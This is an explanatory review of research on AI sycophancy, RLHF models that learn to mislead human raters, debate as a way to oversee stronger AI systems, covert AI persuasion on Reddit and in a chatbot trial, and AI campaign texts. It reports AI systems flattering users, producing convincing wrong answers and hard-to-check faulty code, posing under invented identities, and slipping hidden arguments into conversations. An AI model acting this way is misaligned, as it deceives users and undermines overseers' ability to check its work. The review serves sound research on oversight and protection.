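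A warm, humanlike tone didn't detectably change how people judged the quarrel, so making a chatbot sound less gushing probably won't fix the problem alone. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence.

Participants still preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. People like being told that they are decent. Many participants failed to recognise the flattery and described the chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who sees only one reply has nothing to compare it with. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and readers may not have noticed that it was missing.

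This helps explain why thumbs data can mislead a developer. A user who presses thumbs-up may sincerely believe the advice was good. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little commercial reason to reduce flattery, because it brings users back. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update shows that flattery can become too obvious to be good for business, but subtler flattery might not cause complaints.

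### Sycophancy in 2026 models

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 well-known tests of language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Older models often showed sycophancy by abandoning a correct answer when the user challenged it, and this has largely disappeared. But another form of sycophancy, praising whatever the user already prefers, has become stronger than in the original study. One plausible reason is that developers can easily mark a model down for abandoning a correct answer in arithmetic, but have no answer key for judging the quality of a user's poem.

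Models also still side with the user in quarrels. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For one measure, Klem and Peters described the same conflict to a model twice, once from each side, and counted how often it told both people that they weren't at fault. This avoids having to decide who was right.

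They also compared the consumer apps with the programming interfaces that developers and researchers use. This matters because, in a review they cite, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had tested models mainly through programming interfaces. The apps were generally more sycophantic. Where the gap was largest, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high in the app. At that ratio, a model that gave sycophantic replies 50% of the time through the programming interface would give them 88% of the time in the app. DeepSeek was an exception on the two-sided test, where it sided with both people in 43% of conflicts in the app and 82.3% through the programming interface.

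A single score for a model is therefore a poor guide to what its users will see. It can also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat app, but that one model's behaviour through the same API reversed within two months. Memory can also make models more agreeable. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that earlier conversation had this effect on four of five models, and that a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. OpenAI had seen signs of memory having this effect in some cases during the GPT-4o episode.

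### Raters who accepted wrong answers

Flattery about a quarrel is hard to mark as wrong, but training a model on human approval can also lead it to mislead people about questions that have right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reading questions and programming problems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well with human raters.

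For the reading questions, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their raters checked programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 computing or engineering students to judge work the model produced before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten.

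| | Raters' wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on verdicts about arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance.

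The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, and the students wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from training in general.

The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and seemed to have better evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read than before, so the students had to rely on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. Simplicity doesn't explain why the models won, since a short program with an obvious mistake would have been easier to reject.

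The models were very small by current standards, and three minutes is not long for a passage of several thousand words. Raters with more time or better tools would probably make fewer mistakes. But as models take on harder work, raters may again have too little time to check it properly.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

In all these cases a person heard from only one AI system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed adding an opponent in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. This gives each system a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would not have found alone.

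The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false answer usually depends on other false statements, and the liar has to defend whichever one the opponent attacks. The opponent needs to refute only one, and the judge can then rule on that point alone.

This can save the judge a lot of work. In a board game with ten possible moves at each turn and eight turns left, a judge might have to examine 10⁸, or 100 million, continuations to work out who will win. In a debate, each side picks what it considers the best move at every turn, and the judge looks at only the one continuation that results. Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one written proof can check answers to problems in a class called NP. If the same judge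 watches two perfect players debate, the correct side can win on any problem in PSPACE, a class that most experts believe is far larger.

However, human judges might prefer a wrong answer because it is easier to follow. In an invented example, a patient has to choose between two hospitals, and the wrong answer needs one comparison while the right one needs two.

| | Routine patients who survived | Severe patients who survived | All patients who survived |
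|---|---|---|---|
| North | 99 of 100 (99%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 909 of 1,000 (90.9%) |
| South | 882 of 900 (98%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 962 of 1,000 (96.2%) |

One debater recommends South because its 96% is higher than North's 91%. The other recommends North and explains that South looks better only because it treats mostly routine cases. The first replies that its opponent is splitting up the figures to hide that more people die at North.

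A judge who stops there may well choose South. But the debater for North can ask its opponent which group of patients, routine or severe, does better at South. Neither does, and the judge can confirm this by comparing two pairs of percentages. Debate helps the correct side here if that side has time to reduce a complicated explanation to a simple question, and if the judge cares about the answer. It fails if the judge has already settled on the simple story, or thinks the debater who needs more words must be hiding something. Irving and colleagues recognised that their proposal depended on how well people judge, which can't be established by a mathematical proof.

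### What happened with human judges

In an early study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues found that showing people arguments and counterarguments for both answers to a question didn't make them more accurate.

Khan and colleagues had much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used questions from the same collection of long passages as Wen and colleagues. The debaters could read the passage, but the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

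The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by selecting arguments that an AI judge preferred, and this made judges more accurate. But in Wen's experiment, training a single model to convince people made them less accurate. The difference may be that Khan's debaters each faced an opponent, because persuasiveness then seems to help the side with the better evidence. Khan's debaters were also much stronger models, though, and their judges could see which quotations from the passage were genuine. Without that check, a debater might have won by inventing a quotation.

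Khan's experiment was also a fairly easy test for debate, since the judges lacked only information, which the debaters could quote to them. A judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that AI judges did clearly better with debate than alone on reading questions where they couldn't see the text. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judges could see everything the debaters could, the results were mixed.

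Judges of a reading question also have no prior stake in the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested a subject where they do. People with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it, after hearing either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with the single adviser. The gain was 15.2% among people with mainstream views but only 4.7% among sceptics, whose existing beliefs pulled them away from the truth.

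*Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Recchia and colleagues, is less encouraging. They told people that an AI model was usually but not always right, and tested simple ways to help them spot its errors. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

Both results are possible because arguing against a correct answer can create doubt about it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Someone who always accepts its answers also scores 80. If reading arguments for both sides helps them correct 10 of the 20 errors but also leads them to reject 10 of the 80 correct answers, they still score 80. A more accurate model gives more correct answers that can be wrongly rejected, so a checking method is useful only if people score higher with it than by simply trusting the model.

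These experiments show that an opponent often helps people find the truth. But none of them varied how complicated the true answer was while holding everything else constant, so they don't measure how often a simple wrong answer would beat a complicated right one.

### Arguments too large to check

A debater can also win with a long, complicated argument for a false conclusion when neither side knows where the mistake is. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-argument problem in 2020, after experiments at OpenAI in which people played the debaters.

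A dishonest debater might present an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from other evidence, and says that one of the steps must be false. When the dishonest debater asks which one, a random guess has a 1% chance of being right, and checking ten steps gives only a 10% chance of finding the mistake. The judge is left comparing a detailed case with a vague objection.

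Honesty was expected to win because a lie is easy to refute, but that reason no longer applies when nobody can find the flaw. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because some true conclusions need long arguments too, and the judge can't tell them from the flawed ones. Wen's faulty programs caused a smaller version of this problem, because they were hard to read and the students couldn't find the bug in ten minutes.

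The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the argument fails. The argument may be easy to produce and its mistake practically impossible to find, so an honest debater can lose to an opponent who is no more capable.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They give the two systems different jobs. The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A round goes like this:

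1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in the same way, and they repeat the process until a claim is small enough for a human to judge.

The estimator loses if the prover can show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, so it has a reason to make them accurate. But it never has to point to the flaw. It can give every step of the 100-step argument a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

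To win, the prover now has to name a step where 99% is a bad estimate. It can't identify the false step, and 99 of the 100 steps are true, so given the information it has, 99% is about right for each one. The prover's inability to find the flaw protected it in an ordinary debate, but here it means the prover has no estimate to challenge.

The estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover whose 100 steps are all true. It could give each step a 99% chance of being true and conclude that the whole argument is doubtful. The honest prover can object that a step deserves 100%, but a difference of one percentage point is very hard to demonstrate.

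The researchers therefore prove their result only for stable arguments, meaning those where small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A long chain in which every step must hold is not stable, but an argument from several independent lines of evidence can be. If each of three lines has a 90% chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough, the conclusion has a 99.9% chance of being true (1 − 0.1³). Lowering each line's chance to 89% only reduces that to about 99.87%. For stable arguments, an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

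Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Many mathematical proofs are long chains of steps, while arguments in medicine or history more often draw on separate kinds of evidence. The result is also a theorem about idealised players, not an experiment with people. A human still judges the small claims at the end. If people consistently misjudge those claims, for instance because a familiar falsehood feels true, training would reward the systems for exploiting that mistake.

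## Covert persuasion on Reddit and in an eight-week chatbot trial

In almost all of the experiments so far, people had agreed to read or judge what an AI wrote, usually for pay. In ordinary life, people can ignore a persuader, and two studies came closer to those conditions. On a Reddit forum, AI accounts argued openly but hid that they were AI. In an eight-week trial, people knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know it was arguing for a position.

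### AI accounts on a forum for changing minds

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. If a comment changes someone's mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling the users or the moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the accounts worked and analyses the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The comments came from 33 accounts and had a median length of 226 words.

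For each post, the researchers' system drafted 16 replies, and another language model chose the best one through a tournament. The winner was posted after a random delay. Some replies were based only on the post. For others, a model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

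The accounts also used invented identities. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, mentions one that posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counsellor, and one as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. This is deception by the definitions used earlier, even when the argument was otherwise sound, because the accounts asked readers to give weight to invented experiences.

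The accounts reportedly ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated arguments written in the forum's style. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. The accounts posted about 46 comments each on average, so very roughly one comment in every four to eight won a delta.

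That is a strong result for live arguments with strangers, but the forum made it easier to achieve. Everyone who posted there had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to win anybody's attention. A delta doesn't show how far an opinion moved or how long the change lasted. Some users also doubted that the researchers could tell whether the accounts were arguing with people.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users objected to the lack of consent, the profiling and the false identities. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The team withdrew its draft paper, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

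### The tactics in the comments

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the tactics in each comment. About 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the other person, and 73% conceded a point, so at least about two-thirds did both. Three-quarters cited an outside source such as a study or a law, and 65% appealed to personal experience. In 43%, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma.

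They also looked for eight mental shortcuts described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

| Shortcut | What counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Treating a vivid case as a sign that something is common | 43.8% |
| Representativeness | Judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type or story | 40.5% |
| Attribute substitution | Answering an easier question than the one at issue | 40.4% |
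| Illusion of validity | Being surer than the evidence allows | 27.2% |
| Confirmation bias | Dismissing contrary evidence | 24.4% |
| Law of small numbers | Generalising from a few cases | 20.4% |
| Affect | Letting a feeling replace the reasoning | 19.8% |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring known overall frequencies | 1.4% |

The paper's summary lists confirmation bias among the most prominent shortcuts, but it ranked fifth by these counts. Each shortcut appeared in fewer than half the comments.

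It is unclear whether the accounts exploited biases more than people do, because Jaidka and Ahmed give no human figures for the eight shortcuts. In one comment that the model marked for three shortcuts, the account said it had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. People often argue this way too. Jaidka and Ahmed compare only the accounts' appeals to authority with those in human comments, using earlier studies of the same forum, in which most human counterarguments made no such appeal.

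The analysis also doesn't show what worked. It didn't connect the tactics to deltas, and the released data doesn't record which comments used a personal profile. A comment might have won a delta because of an invented trauma, a real study or a good point.

The labels should be read with some caution. Two people checked 400 of the bias labels and agreed with about 95% of them, but the researchers had used the same sample to improve the labelling rules. The label for targeting someone's identity, which 46% of comments received, seems too broad to measure personal tailoring. In one example, the model applied it to a comment that mentioned American tourists and Europeans.

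### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

The Reddit accounts could post full arguments because the forum exists for arguments. A company that wanted to influence the users of an ordinary chatbot would have to fit its case into conversations about something else. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, clumsily inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler way of inserting views into unrelated conversations.

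They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They then emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring over their preferences from the AI they already used. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

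- 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 used the normal version.
- 632 used the normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against whatever view the person started with. It was to do this in one or two sentences at most, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. Someone asking how to budget after a redundancy might get useful advice and then a remark that a basic income would make such shocks easier to survive.

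The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had reached a third of the people it was supposed to persuade.

The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's home page. By the end of the eight weeks, the chatbot had raised basic income with 60% of the group. The researchers estimate that reaching that many people without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

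Being assigned to the secretly persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. In the hypothetical ballot, the gains were about 1 percentage point for the secretly persuasive chatbot and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point gain could easily be due to chance, since its uncertainty range runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

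### Why low exposure isn't the whole explanation

The hidden arguments probably didn't fail only because few people received them. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If those people had changed their minds about as much as people in the open conversation did (0.36 standard deviations), the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, five times what the researchers found.

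| | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the secretly persuasive chatbot | 0.034 |
| People its arguments reached | 0.068 |
| People its arguments reached, among those with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| People told to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it | 0.17 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

More exposure didn't increase the effect either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but showed no larger effect.

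Some of the gap probably comes from timing. People answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, while most had heard the hidden arguments days or weeks earlier. The larger effect among people with a recent opening fits this, though the researchers made that comparison after the fact and warn against treating it as causal. In the British experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded at that rate, it would have been 0.14 a month later, still twice the 0.068 for people the hidden arguments reached. The researchers didn't measure whether it did, because they cancelled the follow-up survey when the hidden arguments had so little effect.

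The hidden arguments were also very short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many claims, a passing remark or two should have little effect, and a chatbot may not be able to add twenty claims about basic income to a conversation about a household budget without the user noticing.

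Weak models don't explain the result, because both models changed views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation when they argued openly in a separate experiment. During the four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly told it to favour social media when talking to some of them. This secret instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore noticeably shift opinions when the conversation is already about the subject.

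### What users noticed

Even brief remarks made some people suspicious. People who had the secretly persuasive version rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased, than people who had the normal version rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These averages include the 40% who never encountered the arguments, so the effect on the others was probably larger.

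But during the trial, these users sent about as many messages as the rest and trusted the service about as much. The researchers paid them to keep using it, so the trial can't show how many would otherwise have left.

The open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as the hidden arguments and increased people's sense of bias and persuasion ten to twelve times as much. The comparison is loose, because one set of ratings covered a single conversation and the other covered a service people had used for months. But it suggests that a company can't easily make hidden arguments stronger without making them more obvious.

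### How far the trial's result extends

The trial's design probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be in real life. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep talking, and added features that created openings for persuasion. They expect even smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election. A company could try to push users to the left or right on every subject rather than one, but that would change many more replies and give outside auditors more chances to detect it.

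Other features of the trial may have made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions mild and didn't train the models to persuade, although such training had made chatbots more effective in the British experiments. The chatbot also didn't use slanted sources, which might influence people without any visible argument. Participants had known the service for only four weeks before the hidden arguments began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material.

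The sample leaned towards Democrats and regular voters. The researchers invited nearly five million people and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, so the participants may be unusual in other ways.

### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 US midterms, some campaigns tried to start persuasive conversations by text message. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a person usually writes and sends the first text, and an AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells this service, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026.

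Few of the customers wanted publicity, but Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, spoke to CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). He said he was "personally pretty against AI" but saw the texts as a way to make people feel heard. The chatbots work from campaign-approved material. They record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

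Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The message said it came from a virtual assistant. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 people, about 0.9%, responded. Taylor won easily, so the texts almost certainly didn't decide the result. Even if the chatbot had persuaded a remarkable one in ten respondents to switch, Taylor would have gained only about 1,000 votes.

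Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. It also reported sending 2.5 million messages and having 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages. That is lower than the response rate, but both figures could be right if the company texts each person several times. If 10% of people respond, 1% to 2% of those contacted have a conversation long enough to resemble the ones in experiments.

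People in the older texting business object to persuasive bots. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately that they are talking to one. California and North Dakota already require campaigns to disclose this in the first message. Justice also says a disclaimer defeats the purpose, which was human contact. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive campaigns, worries that a bot using the candidate's voice will give false information or that someone will trick it into saying something horrific.

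Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, says campaigns have sent so many texts that people hate them, and that better writing doesn't solve that. A woman in Ohio who received up to five texts a day told NPR that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have no idea who was behind it.

### Voters who ask a chatbot for help

A chatbot doesn't have this problem when the voter starts the conversation. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were asking AI about the elections, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Someone given the wrong polling date can miss their chance to vote, even if the chatbot never tries to persuade them.

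These questions make up a small share of what people ask. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. Velez and colleagues found that about 0.7% of conversations on their own service concerned the midterms.

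The share of conversations that touch on a subject can understate how many people are exposed to it, though, because each person has many conversations. In the basic income trial, the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of people. If someone asks Claude one question about the election among 200 others that autumn, it barely affects the percentage, but the answer could still affect their vote.

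The September figures also came from several weeks before the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share for elections or voting was about ten times what it had been in September, and there was little time left for an effect to fade.

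Most people asked for information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to want help deciding in contests that get little coverage, such as votes for judges and ballot measures. A chatbot could probably also influence them most in those contests. Lin and colleagues' chatbots, for example, influenced opinions of a little-known ballot measure far more than the choice between Harris and Trump. However, Lin and colleagues had instructed those chatbots to persuade, and Anthropic's figures don't show that Claude was steering anybody.

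### Is real-world AI persuasion missing?

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that if AI could out-persuade experts in the real world, somebody would have seen it by now. Campaigns in the midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and did very badly. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

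Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

The election results are weak evidence about chatbots. AI-made adverts can't answer questions or adapt to the viewer, so their failure reveals little about conversations. A polling error of four points could also hide an effect of one point in the opposite direction. The low reply rates are more convincing, because they measure whether people engage at all, a step that paid experiments skip. Tadepalli compares those experiments with the work of a canvasser, who first has to get people to listen. Linch reaches a similar judgement, putting AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional.

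The Reddit experiment is an exception that supports the point about attention. The accounts were very persuasive, but the forum gave them a steady supply of people who wanted an argument. Their comments were also about as long as the chatbot's case in the open conversation about basic income. Few other places offer a persuader both willing readers and room for comments of that length.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations overstate the danger, but they don't call it negligible. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations could matter in a close election. If a million voters used a chatbot secretly instructed to favour one of two candidates, and 1% of them (10,000) switched to that candidate as a result, the margin would change by 20,000 votes. The company wouldn't need anyone to answer a text, because these voters would already be using its chatbot. This calculation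 assumes that the trial's uncertain 1-point estimate is correct, and the researchers expect a smaller effect in a prominent race.

Exposure may not stay as low as it was in 2026. More people used Claude during that year's midterms than during any earlier American election, and the more they ask it about politics, the more opportunities a covert persuader would have. For now, a company would have the best chance of changing the result of a judicial race or ballot measure, where many voters are undecided and ask for advice.

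## Warnings and other protections for individuals

Someone who asks a chatbot about a judicial race can't see whether anyone has instructed it to favour a candidate. A simple way to protect people would be to warn them beforehand that this can happen. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a warning of a few sentences is enough.

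### A short warning before the conversation

In two studies, 3,208 Americans rated their views, talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges, and rated their views again. The chatbot argued against each person's first rating, or for a randomly chosen side if that rating was near the middle of the scale.

In the first study, 1,992 participants discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was an average of five answers, including a choice between two campaigning charities for a $100 donation. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5.

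Some participants first read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present only one side, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the second study, another group read both this warning and a specific one, which told them that the chatbot had instructions to make them agree (or disagree) with the question they were about to discuss.

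The general warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points in the first study and 3.2 in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding the specific warning brought the reduction to 3.5 points, which was not detectably different from 3.2. The specific warning may have added little because a chatbot's first few sentences usually reveal which side it is arguing for.

Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. People who read no warning moved 8.4 points on average, so a warned person would still move about 4 points.

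The 48% is less certain than its range suggests. When the researchers averaged the reductions in points, which weights the studies and topics differently, they got 2.1, only a quarter of 8.4. But part of the 8.4 points probably wasn't persuasion, because people who give an extreme first answer tend to give a milder one later anyway. Warnings can't prevent that, so they may have blocked a larger share of the chatbot's real influence than these figures imply.

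Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but people who trust AI in general can still dismiss an accurate answer because they have just read a warning. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this, since they chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, where people could resist the chatbot without rejecting an accurate answer.

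### Labels, motives and accusations of bias

A simpler notice would say only that the text comes from an AI. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to tell people when they are talking with one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared such a label with a fuller disclosure. The 1,500 British participants talked with a chatbot described in the survey as coming from a campaign promoting a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent AI label throughout. A third group saw the label and read the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a named position, use facts and evidence, and hide its goal.

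The label made no difference, probably because it told people nothing new. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Labels on written text do no better. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans the same AI-written messages about policies. They told some people that an expert AI had written the messages, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.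 But people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still change their minds because of it.

Accusing an AI of political bias has more effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that AI can be biased despite its developers' efforts. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this second message added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

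| Conversation | What people read | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| British policy issues | The chatbot is an AI | None detectable |
| British policy issues | It is an AI, and these are its instructions | About 50% |
| Economic misconceptions | AI can be biased, though developers try to correct this | None detectable |
| Economic misconceptions | ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 23% |
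| Economic misconceptions | The same, plus facts about Altman's politics | 28% |
| Housing and other American issues | People can prompt models to persuade or manipulate | 46% |

The notices that worked all gave people a reason to suspect the chatbot of taking sides. Telling people only that it was an AI, or that AI can be biased, had no effect. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and subjects, but it suggests that people discount a source more for having a motive than for being fallible.

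Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the instruction telling it to hide its goal may have been what alarmed them. The experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the rest of the disclosure.

These warnings work against hidden intent, apparently by making people argue back. People who had read the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and disputed more. Neither study found that people stopped engaging.

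### Why warnings do less against flattery

Arguing back is harder when the chatbot agrees with you. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. A banner with one of three messages stayed above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships.

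The two fuller banners lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made the chatbot seem slightly less objective. But they didn't make people noticeably less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to make amends. The experiment couldn't rule out a small benefit, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling the banners didn't change. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. The researchers worry that such banners give "a false sense of protection", since users who feel sceptical enough may see no need to ask anyone else.

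### What a warning can cost

DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful, so their warnings made people reject good information. Without a warning, 34% of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. People who read that warning were also less willing to let an AI challenge their views again.

Both versions of that warning used true statements. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A politician could therefore make either party's supporters distrust an accurate chatbot without saying anything false.

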